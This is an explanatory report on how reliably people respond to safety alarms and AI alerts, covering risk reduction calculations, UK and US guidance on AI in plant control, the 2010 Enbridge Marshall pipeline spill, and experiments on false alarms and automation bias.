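When a detector alerts a person and the person has to act, protection requires both to succeed. Engineers call this a series arrangement. With a detector that misses 5% of hazards and a typical person:

- Chance that both succeed: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.
- Probability of failure on demand: 14.5%.
- Risk reduction factor: 1 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 6.9.

So the site could not claim even a factor of ten. With the highest permitted human reliability, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, which gives a factor of about 17. If the valve also fails on 1% of demands, the two factors fall to 6.5 and 14.5.

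Better detection would not help much when a typical person responds to the alert. A second detector that also misses 5% of hazards, and fails independently of the first, would cut the share of undetected hazards to 0.25%. The complete chain would still fail on 10.2% of demands, a risk reduction factor of 9.8. More detectors could bring the factor closer to ten but not above it.

More sensitive detection may make the protection worse. Suppose engineers lower the detector's threshold so that it misses only 1% of hazards but gives many more false alarms. In experiments, people tend to respond less to alarms that are usually false. If the person's failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, the chain would succeed on 79% of demands (0.99 × 0.80), and the risk reduction factor would drop from 6.9 to 4.8, even though the detector's data sheet would show an improvement.

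All these figures are based on the assumption that the detector and the person fail independently. That is doubtful in an emergency, because the event that damages a detector's cable may also fill the control room with smoke or set off two hundred other alarms.

### Confirming an alert and watching independently

Companies often present human review as an extra layer of safety. Whether it is one depends on what happens when the person does nothing.

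If the example detector could shut the plant down by itself, and the valve never failed, the detector would fail on 5% of demands, a risk reduction factor of 20. Requiring a typical person to confirm each alert first would cut the factor to 6.9. The review reduces needless shutdowns, which may be worthwhile, but it nearly triples the chance that a real hazard gets through. A person who only confirms alerts can't catch hazards the detector misses, because those produce no alert.

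A person who watches the plant independently can catch those misses. If the detector shuts the plant down automatically and the person can also shut it down, a hazard gets through only when both fail. Engineers call this a parallel arrangement. If the detector failed on 5% of demands and the person on 10%, both would fail on 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which is a risk reduction factor of 200.

That figure is almost certainly too generous, because HSE's one in ten is for a person responding to an alarm, and noticing a silent gas leak without an alarm is much harder. If the watcher noticed and acted on half of the hazards, the factor would be 40.

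| Arrangement | Fails on | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Detector shuts the plant down automatically | 5% of demands | 20 |
| Typical person must confirm each alert | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| Person at the best permitted figure must confirm each alert | 5.95% | 17 |
| Automatic shutdown, plus a separate watcher who catches half of hazards | 2.5% | 40 |
| Typical person must confirm each alert and also notices half of the hazards the detector misses | about 12% | 8.2 |

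The last row describes a common arrangement, in which a control-room operator answers the detector's alerts and also watches the screens. Watching the screens raises the factor only from 6.9 to 8.2, because every shutdown still depends on the same person, who is assumed to fail on one in ten hazards, including those they notice without an alert.

Independence is also hard to maintain. Steam that hides a leak from a camera will also hide it from someone watching the same picture. Someone who knows a good detector is running may stop looking. If the watcher in the fourth row relied completely on the detector, the factor would go back to 20, although the site would still nominally have two layers of protection.

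A site that wants to keep human judgement but lose less protection can have the plant shut down unless someone cancels within a set time, such as 60 seconds. The plant then still shuts down if the operator is absent or overloaded. The protection fails only if the detector misses the hazard or someone wrongly cancels. If people wrongly cancelled 2% of true alerts, the risk reduction factor would be about 14.5, roughly twice the factor when a typical person has to confirm the alert. The carbon monoxide rules for coal mines are similar, since miners must leave unless the cause is known to be harmless.

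Automatic shutdown also carries risk, because stopping and restarting a refinery unit can be dangerous. A detector with as many false alarms as the example monitor would shut the unit down every day. Human confirmation may be the only workable option for such a detector, in which case the site should claim the lower factor.

### What regulators would let AI decide

British health and safety law sets goals and mostly leaves the method open, so HSE applies it to AI as to any other technology. HSE has no list of decisions that AI may or may not make. A company that wants a model to shut down a compressor must assess the risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. That test does not rule out an automatic decision by AI. But a company that credited the model with reducing risk by a factor of more than ten would presumably have to show that it met the same functional-safety standards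 as any other shutdown system.

AI is already used to control equipment and process plant. This was one of the four main areas of use in an HSE report that drew on around 250 case studies of AI in regulated industries, according to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025).

HSE has also studied the safe use of AI in process safety at sites where major accidents are possible, with support from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that researches AI risks. The project is probably SAFEHAZ, which HSE's research centre leads with a partner organisation, Emlyn Square. SAFEHAZ appears in the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. HSE mentions the research in its statement on AI but gives no findings, and its list of scientific publications, updated in July (HSE, 2026), contains no report on it.

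A newer HSE project, ThinkSHARP, bears more directly on the one-in-ten figure. It examines how cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, affects human performance in major-hazard industries. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) announced the project's survey in March, in which Emlyn Square asked engineers and safety professionals about their use of AI tools. If operators who rely on AI get worse at diagnosing faults themselves, a figure based on operators who work without it may be too optimistic. As part of its 2026/27 work, HSE also plans to publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI.

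The most detailed official advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

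Its firmest advice is that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can make up plausible but false information. The agencies expect companies to use these models mainly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant. For the plant itself, they describe smaller predictive models that can detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, or run inside a local controller to spot anomalies and help maintain a safe state.

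How much freedom an AI model should have depends on whether it only advises or also acts. CISA and its partners suggest putting a model's recommendations through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution when a model directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which stops short of a ban. They also recommend setting performance thresholds below which a plant returns to non-AI systems.

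The guidance sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate, but the agencies ask companies to know how their system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, the comparison on which the example monitor did so poorly. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook a hazard when the AI misses it. They suggest training people to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. The agencies hold that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

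The advice to keep a human in the loop makes good sense when a model is about to open a valve, raise a temperature or restart a pump, since a wrong action could create a hazard and waiting for approval usually does little harm. The advice needs more care for an emergency shutdown, where waiting is often dangerous. In the example above, compulsory confirmation cut the detector's risk reduction factor from 20 to 6.9. The agencies do not distinguish between these cases, though they do mention safety thresholds and alternative sensors as ways to involve people at chosen points without requiring approval of every action.

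Neither HSE's statement nor the joint guidance deals specifically with AI that filters alarms, although alarm floods like the one at Milford Haven make filtering an obvious use for AI. Deciding that an alarm is false and hiding it seems to be a safety decision, even if the software is only meant to shorten the list. A filter that wrongly hid 3% of true alarms would reduce the example chain's factor from 6.9 to 5.9. If the quieter control room also halved the person's failure rate to 5%, the factor would rise to 8.0. A site would have to measure both effects to know whether the filter helped. Using AI to rank or group alarms while keeping them all visible would avoid hiding true ones, though operators might still ignore those at the bottom.

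Under either approach, AI is probably least contentious as an early warning in front of a conventional shutdown system that works without it. HSE already gives ordinary alarms this role, since an operator who responds in time prevents a demand on the safety system. At the example site, with four hazards a year, the detector and a typical person would deal with 3.42 of them on average and leave 0.58 for the shutdown system. If the model failed completely, the shutdown system would have to handle all four, so a cautious designer would build it for four demands a year.

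## The Marshall pipeline spill: correct alarms that people explained away

HSE's one-in-ten figure covers any failure by an operator to act correctly on an alarm, whether the operator misses it or considers it carefully and reaches the wrong conclusion. On July 25, 2010, control-room staff at the pipeline company Enbridge received correct alarms from a ruptured oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Within minutes they consulted a specialist and settled on a harmless explanation. They later restarted the pipeline twice, and learned of the rupture only when an outsider phoned, 17 hours after it happened.

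The pipeline, Line 6B, carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day from Indiana to Ontario. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. About 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report. The pipe broke at cracks that an inspection had detected in 2005, so better leak detection could have shortened the spill but not prevented it.

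### Seventeen hours of alarms

The rupture came while staff were shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour stop, when they expected pressures to fall.

| Time | Signals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | Three pressure and station alarms at the Marshall pumping station, almost at once | The control-room operator completes the planned shutdown |
| By 6:05 p.m. | The most severe type of leak alarm, and more pressure alarms | A leak-detection analyst blames a vapour gap in the line |
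| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Staff restart the line and pump for 59 minutes |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms, with pressure never above 4 pounds per square inch | Staff pump for another 32 minutes |
| 10:16 a.m. | No new alarms, because the line is shut | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look, and agrees to a third start |
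| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek | Staff close the valves by 11:18 |

The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. If staff had left the line shut, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons.

The analyst attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid. This was a reasonable first guess, because column separation is common during shutdowns and restarts and, like a rupture, causes low pressure and a mismatch between the oil entering and leaving the line. Operators usually treat column separation by pumping in more oil until the gap closes, but if the line has ruptured, this makes the spill larger.

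Other evidence counted against column separation. Column separation usually forms at high points, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. A shift leader estimated that the gap would take about 20 minutes to fill, but after almost an hour there was still no pressure. By then staff were pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Roughly four-fifths of the oil was missing. The control-room operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking."

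Information was also lost at the shift change. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain facts verbally but kept no written record. The night operator said nobody had told him about the evening's alarms. An operator on the following shift looked back through the data, saw the large pressure drop at the time of the shutdown and reported it to his shift leader.

### How software infers a leak from flow and pressure

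The leak alarms on Line 6B came from software that compared the flow and pressure in the line with a hydraulic model's predictions. Most of the line had no sensor that could detect oil outside the pipe. The model used the pipe's dimensions and elevation, and live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density. The software raised an alarm if the oil entering a section exceeded what the model could account for by more than a threshold amount. It checked for imbalances over five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours, with the shortest period for the largest leaks.

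Meters are never exact, so a small imbalance may be only measurement error. Suppose the error over five minutes is random, with a standard deviation of 1% of the flow, and the threshold is three standard deviations. The software would catch a leak of 3% of the flow about half the time. Measurement error alone would cause a false alarm in 0.135% of five-minute periods, or about 142 times a year. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce that to about three a year, but a leak would have to be a third larger to be caught as often.

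Waiting longer lets the software detect smaller leaks because random errors partly cancel out. Over two hours, the standard deviation in this example falls to about 0.2% of the flow. The software then has an even chance of detecting a 0.6% leak, with about six false alarms a year. However, at Line 6B's normal flow, the 0.6% leak would spill about 6,000 gallons in two hours, while the 3% leak would spill about 1,200 gallons in five minutes. Waiting also doesn't correct a meter that always reads 1% high.

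The imbalance at Marshall was so large that almost any threshold would have caught it. The problem was that staff had good reason to distrust the software. Its model assumed a pipe full of liquid, so its results were unreliable whenever a vapour gap was present. Starting and stopping the pumps also disturbed the readings. On the night of the restarts, valves at another pumping station were closed for an inspection, and the software received no live pressures from that station until the analyst corrected the settings.

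The alarms also cleared whenever the line shut down, because there was no longer any flow to compare, so an alarm clearing at shutdown was not evidence that the pipe was intact. Yet two operators told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall once the first leak alarm had cleared.

### Why five people accepted one explanation

Five people on the night shift discussed the alarms: the control-room operator, two shift leaders, the analyst and an on-call supervisor. The others relied on the analyst, who called the alarm "false" and suggested restarting with more pumping power. NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although the job carried no such authority. The five reviews were therefore little more reliable than one. If each person had judged the evidence independently and been wrong one time in ten, all five would have been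 wrong only once in 100,000 cases.

Past experience made the explanation easy to believe. Analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst said three in five calls were due to column separation. The accident report lists four serious Enbridge pipeline accidents between 1991 and 2010, about one every five years. At 2,000 alarm calls a year, that would be one rupture per 10,000 calls, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right.

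However, the record for the whole network was a poor guide to this pipeline. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. The operators did not check the alarm history or the elevation of the line before accepting the analyst's view. Laboratory experiments, covered in the next section, test more directly how false alarms affect people's responses.

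Staff also took the lack of calls as evidence that there was no spill. The regional manager pointed out that nobody had phoned to report one, and said that people would notice and smell a rupture. But residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a gas leak, found none and left. Nobody in the control room contacted anyone near Marshall to ask.

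Similar cases had occurred before Marshall. In 2005, the NTSB examined 13 accidents on liquid pipelines and found that control-room operators had been slow to recognise the leak in ten of them.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule meant to prevent this. In March 1991 another of its pipelines had ruptured in Minnesota and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff there also blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Afterwards the company required staff to shut down and isolate a line if nobody could establish a reason for abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. EPA's *Enbridge Consent Decree Response to Public Comments* (2017) calls the mistakes in the two spills nearly identical.

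The rule was weak because any accepted reason could stop the clock, even if no one had confirmed that it was correct. An analyst's plausible guess therefore had the same effect as an inspection of the pipe.

Enbridge's procedure for column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipeline, required staff to shut the line down if the gap had not closed within ten minutes. During the first restart, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten-minute count only after the estimated time needed to fill the gap. That estimate was 20 minutes, so the draft would have required a stop about half an hour after pumping began, but the staff pumped for 59 minutes. One operator told investigators that people had become used to exceeding the limit.

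Another procedure might have exposed the rupture on the first evening. It required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff if three or more leak triggers occurred. A sudden pressure drop, a pumping station that shut itself down and an active leak alarm were among the triggers, and all three occurred within about five minutes of the rupture. The line was already shutting down, so the important step would have been to send someone to look.

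The procedures also left it unclear who should decide whether an alarm indicated a leak. Control-room staff expected the analyst to call an alarm "valid" or "false", and if it was false, they could restart the line without a supervisor's approval. But the analysts' own instructions did not use those words. They required analysts to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the control-room operator. After the accident, the night analyst said it was the operator's job to determine whether there was a leak. The operator had the authority to stop the line but relied on the analyst to judge whether there was a reason to do so.

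Enbridge's spill plan assumed that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes, but the company had no good evidence that its staff could do this. Operators practised leaks on a simulator once a year, but the simulator did not include the leak-detection alarms, and analysts and supervisors did not train with the operators.

### Proof of a leak or proof of safety

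When the evidence is ambiguous, whether pumping continues depends on what staff have to prove. If they need proof of a leak before they stop, they keep pumping while they argue about the cause, whereas requiring proof that the line is safe keeps it shut until someone has checked. The ten-minute rule appeared to require proof of safety, but in practice an unverified explanation was enough to continue, so the rule worked as if staff needed proof of a leak to stop.

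The mine rules on carbon monoxide are stricter, since miners may not stay underground just because an alarm has a likely explanation. A similar pipeline rule might require a person to inspect the line, or a shut section to hold its pressure, before staff restart the line after a leak alarm.

The cost rule from the first section gives a rough idea of when such a check is worthwhile. Suppose the check costs $1 million in lost deliveries and labour, and the restarts accounted for 81% of the $767 million clean-up bill, or about $621 million. Checking first is then cheaper if the probability of a rupture is above 1/622, or 0.16%. At 5 a.m., with four-fifths of the oil missing and no pressure beyond Marshall, the probability was surely far higher.

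The same calculation shows why a company would not stop for every leak alarm. At 2,000 alarms a year, $1 million checks would cost $2 billion annually. If only one alarm in 10,000 indicates a rupture, the probability of a rupture when an alarm has no supporting evidence is also well below the threshold. A workable rule would need to reserve the full check for combinations of signals, as Enbridge's list of leak triggers did, and prevent staff from explaining the signals away one at a time.

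### Penalties and the consent decree

In July 2012 the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), cited Enbridge for 24 violations and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. Eleven violations concerned the control room's failure to follow procedures, and three concerned its failure to stop the line when it received the alarms. Another was for letting an unqualified person operate the line. The operator on duty when the line ruptured had 29 years' experience but was requalifying under a mentor after six months' leave.

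A much larger settlement followed in 2016, covering Marshall and a smaller spill in Illinois. The Department of Justice's *United States, Enbridge Reach $177 Million Settlement After 2010 Oil Spills* put the cost of the required safety measures at no less than $110 million. The Clean Water Act penalties were $61 million for Marshall and $1 million for Illinois, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Enbridge Agrees to Pay Civil Penalties Over Pipeline Spills* (2016). Enbridge also agreed to reimburse the government for more than $5.4 million in clean-up costs, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Enbridge resolves federal charges stemming from 2010 pipeline leaks* (2016) reported.

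The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It required better leak detection and control-room operations, and an independent third party to help verify compliance. The progress reports, such as Enbridge (2020), list leak alarms and temporary suspensions of the leak-detection software, so regulators could also see when the software was out of use.

The company bore these penalties, and the NTSB attributed the prolonged spill to failures across the organisation. Enbridge temporarily moved three operators and two shift leaders to other jobs. It also banned staff from overriding approved procedures, introduced written shift handovers and limited analysts to stating whether an alarm was valid.

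### Current US rules on leak detection and control rooms

Federal law now requires an effective leak-detection system on most pipelines that carry hazardous liquids. Each operator must evaluate whether its system protects people, property and the environment, based on factors such as the length of the line, the speed of detection and the leak history. These duties are in 49 CFR 195.444, reproduced in PocketLaw's *§ 195.444 Leak detection*. Lines built before October 2019 had until October 1, 2024, to comply. The section does not specify the smallest leak a system must detect, a maximum detection time or an acceptable false-alarm rate.

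Companies that use leak-detection software must also follow RP 1130, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API). It advises staff to evaluate each alarm individually rather than assume it has the same cause as earlier ones. It also warns that too many alarms can make people complacent. The 2007 edition was in force during the Marshall spill, and eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline* still listed it in June 2026. The regulations did not make RP 1175, API's separate guide to managing a leak-detection programme, binding.

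Under 49 CFR 195.446, pipeline companies must define each person's role in the control room, manage fatigue and have a written alarm plan that includes a monthly check for instruments that have produced false alarms. They must also train control-room operators together with the people they would work with in an emergency, as NTSB recommended after Marshall. The regulations define a control-room operator, or "controller", as someone with "operational authority and accountability" for running the line remotely. An analyst who only advises does not seem to fit that definition.

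Under newer rules, an unanticipated or unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes normally counts as notice of a potential rupture. The rules also require companies to close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture on certain lines built or replaced since April 2023.

Neither limit would clearly have prevented what happened at Marshall, even if it had applied there. Staff expected the pressure to fall during a shutdown and thought they could explain why it stayed low. Once they knew about the rupture, they closed the valves in about a minute, well within the 30-minute limit.

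### Using a model to judge the alarms

RP 1130 describes automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as a desirable feature. An AI model trained on past alarms could do this, and its task would be much the same as that of the analysts at Marshall. High accuracy would be weak evidence that the model could recognise a leak, because a model that labelled every alarm "column separation" would almost always be right.

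Developers would probably have to simulate most of the ruptures they train and test on, including the 299 needed to support a miss rate below 1%. The tests would have to include shutdowns, restarts and missing sensor readings, because a model that performed well on a steadily flowing line might fail under the conditions at Marshall.

Such a model could be useful even if most of its warnings were wrong. Suppose it flagged 95% of ruptures and 1% of harmless alarms. With 2,000 alarms a year and a rupture every five years, it would flag about 20 harmless alarms annually. Only about 0.9% of its warnings would be real ruptures, but that is well above the 0.16% at which a $1 million check was worthwhile. The company could let the model trigger a check but not cancel one, so that a wrong "column separation" label would not be enough to restart the pumps.

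## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alerts

The staff at Marshall had dealt with years of harmless leak alarms, but an accident report can't show how they would have responded if more of those alarms had been real. Experimenters can vary the share of real alarms and keep everything else the same. Most have tested students who work at a computer with an alert system that makes planned mistakes.

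### Matching responses to the share of true alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

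Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who matches also ignores a quarter of the real hazards, or three quarters of them when only 25% of alarms are true. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, responding to every alarm is the better choice in all three conditions under the cost rule from the first section.

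People at real sites can often check an alert before they act on it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out when checking is the best choice. Suppose a check costs C and always reveals the truth. With p, F and M as in the cost rule, checking is cheaper than acting at once if C < (1 − p) × F, and cheaper than ignoring the alert if C < p × M. The person should therefore check when

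C ÷ M < p < 1 − C ÷ F.

With F = 1, M = 1,000 and C = 0.1, this means checking whenever the probability of a hazard is between 0.01% and 90%. Every alert from the example monitor is therefore worth checking, even though under 1% of them are true. The rule fails if the hazard escalates during the check, or if the check doesn't reveal the truth, as at Marshall, where the check was a call to an analyst who made a guess.

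Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people handled alerts while doing another task. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of alerts that were true, the share people acted on without checking rose by about seven points. People checked more when the alerts were less reliable, broadly as the rule recommends.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when the system is silent, for example by giving full attention to other work. In principle, misses should reduce only reliance, and false alarms should reduce only compliance, because people can still trust a system's silence if it often gives false alarms but never misses a hazard.

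Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students responded to unreliable alerts. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to report it. One group had no aid to alert them to these failures, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in only 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

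| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a true alert | no alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alerts that students reported as failures | no alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students reported as failures | no alerts | none given | 35% | none given |
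| Failures missed by the aid that students missed too | no aid | none missed | none missed | 5% |

Students whose aid missed failures relied on it less when it was silent, as expected. They kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the aid had missed, but they did worse at the joystick task. When an alert sounded, they responded as quickly as students with a perfect aid.

After a true alert, students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid typically needed. They also did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even while the alert was silent, although their aid was silent only when the gauge was safe.

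Dixon and colleagues could not say why. Students may have noticed false alarms more than misses and lost trust in the whole system. The sound may also have distracted them, since the false-alarm aid sounded 72 times in 80 trials, while the other unreliable aid sounded only eight times.

Other studies have produced different results. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. The two reactions were similar in relative terms, since the share of wrong alerts had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences had risen three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People appear far more sensitive to misses only when the changes are compared in percentage points.

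### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Managers also sometimes respond to false alarms by changing the alarm system. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors still reported gas and fire to the bridge, but the alarm would not sound across the rig unless someone on the bridge set it off. Williams testified that the reason given was to avoid waking people at three in the morning for false alarms. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as a way to keep minor local alarms from waking everyone.

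Transocean's concern was reasonable, because a crew woken by false alarms every week may well respond more slowly to a real one. But the setting made the alarm depend on someone on the bridge, and HSE usually assumes that such a person fails one time in ten. Fixing or moving the sensors that caused the false alarms would have let people sleep without adding that human step. Williams's testimony does not establish that an automatic alarm would have saved any of the 11.

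### The 70% figure

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid had significantly improved or worsened performance. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the percentage of its decisions to alert or stay silent that were correct. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability.

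*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), an analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the 95% confidence interval for that figure as 63% to 77%. Its own estimate, based on effect sizes in 34 comparisons from 12 studies, was 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

Little evidence supports any crossing point. All nine comparisons in which an aid made performance worse came from two studies by the same research group, one of which was the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

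The 70% figure, whatever its exact value, concerns whether an aid is useful on average and should not be used as a safety threshold. One aid in the data was correct 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the signals, and it still helped people. If such an aid were a site's only gas detector, it would fail on 60% of demands, six times the SIL 1 limit.

Overall reliability also depends on how many easy cases are counted, which is why even the disconnected monitor from the first section would pass a 70% reliability test. Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. The tool's reliability was above the whole interval around their 65% estimate when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none.

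The researchers found no statistically reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, an aid helped substantially even though only 23% of its alerts were true.

### Automation bias

People can also trust a system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to overlook problems that the system does not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). EU law on high-risk AI, covered later, addresses this bias.

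In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often students failed to respond to events. When an otherwise reliable aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. Both groups had accurate instruments that showed what was happening.

Participants missed 41% of events in that experiment, compared with 5% in the gauge experiment, probably because the students with the gauge knew their aid missed most failures and kept looking. People may be least prepared for a miss when the system rarely makes one. Even so, a poor detector can still leave more hazards unnoticed overall. If a detector misses 5% of hazards and people overlook 41% of those, about 2% of all hazards go unnoticed, compared with 4% if the detector misses 80% and people overlook 5% of those.

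Trained professionals make errors of commission too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

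A larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses had a similar result. Participants rated their concern about each of ten patients, sometimes with an AI prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. This decline presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

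### Do graded alerts and explanations help?

A graded alert shows how likely the hazard is, for example by using different signals for "possible leak" and "probable leak". This should help people decide which alerts to act on, but the measured benefit is modest. In Schuler's experiments, participants who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who learned from experience.

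The format of the information may matter more. Schuler cites a study in which 48 physicians worked out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They succeeded in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of people. By analogy, control room operators might judge an alert better if they were told "7 of the last 1,000 alerts like this were real" rather than "0.7%".

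Showing a model's confidence can also increase over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated items about which an AI model was unsure. They tended to rely too much on the model's judgment when they also saw its confidence, or its evidence and reasoning. Showing two model outputs with opposite judgments seemed to reduce this over-reliance.

Under the cost rule, a graded alert such as "possible leak" with a 1% probability still justifies action if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, but people who match their responses to the probability would ignore almost all such alerts. A site that uses graded alerts therefore needs to specify a response to each grade, including the lowest.

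Explanations don't always help people judge an AI's recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the nursing experiment, some participants saw notes on the relevant patient data, but the notes had very little influence compared with the AI's prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

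A review of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations do help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A camera image with a box drawn around a suspected flame probably meets that condition, because the person can look at the box and see whether there is a fire. A list of the sensor readings that most influenced an "anomaly" score probably doesn't meet it.

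According to the same review, people over-rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. This approach would suit a weekly check of inspection images better than a gas alert, where the delay could be dangerous.

Some companies send a person only the cases the model is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items, 76 of which the model had answered wrongly. Seeing the model's top answers made people more accurate on the items it had got right. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it had got wrong, where people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. For hazard alerts the model is unsure about, it may be better to show the reviewer the image or sensor trace before the model's label.

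### Second reviewers, planted alerts and workload

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether either reviewer can order a shutdown alone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true alerts, independently of the other. If either can order a shutdown, only 1% of true alerts fail to trigger one, because both reviewers would have to dismiss the same alert. If both must agree, 19% fail to trigger one, nearly double the rate with a single reviewer.

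Two reviewers are doubtfully independent if both see the same AI advice. Very experienced radiologists were wrong in 54.5% of cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even if two of them erred independently, both would be wrong in about 30% of those cases, and the true figure would probably be higher because the same suggestion misled them both. It would help if the second reviewer decided without seeing the AI's label or the first reviewer's verdict. The Marshall staff failed to judge independently in this way when they deferred to the analyst.

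Planted alerts, which are realistic tests mixed in with ordinary alerts, let a site measure how often its staff wrongly dismiss a true alert. They might also improve responses by raising the share of alerts that call for action. For the example monitor, one planted alert a day would raise that share from 0.7% to about 41%. If people matched their responses to the share, they would respond much more often, but the experiments above did not test this. Planted alerts would not work if staff learned to recognise them. The site would also have to cancel each test before anyone evacuated or shut down a unit, without teaching people to wait for the cancellation.

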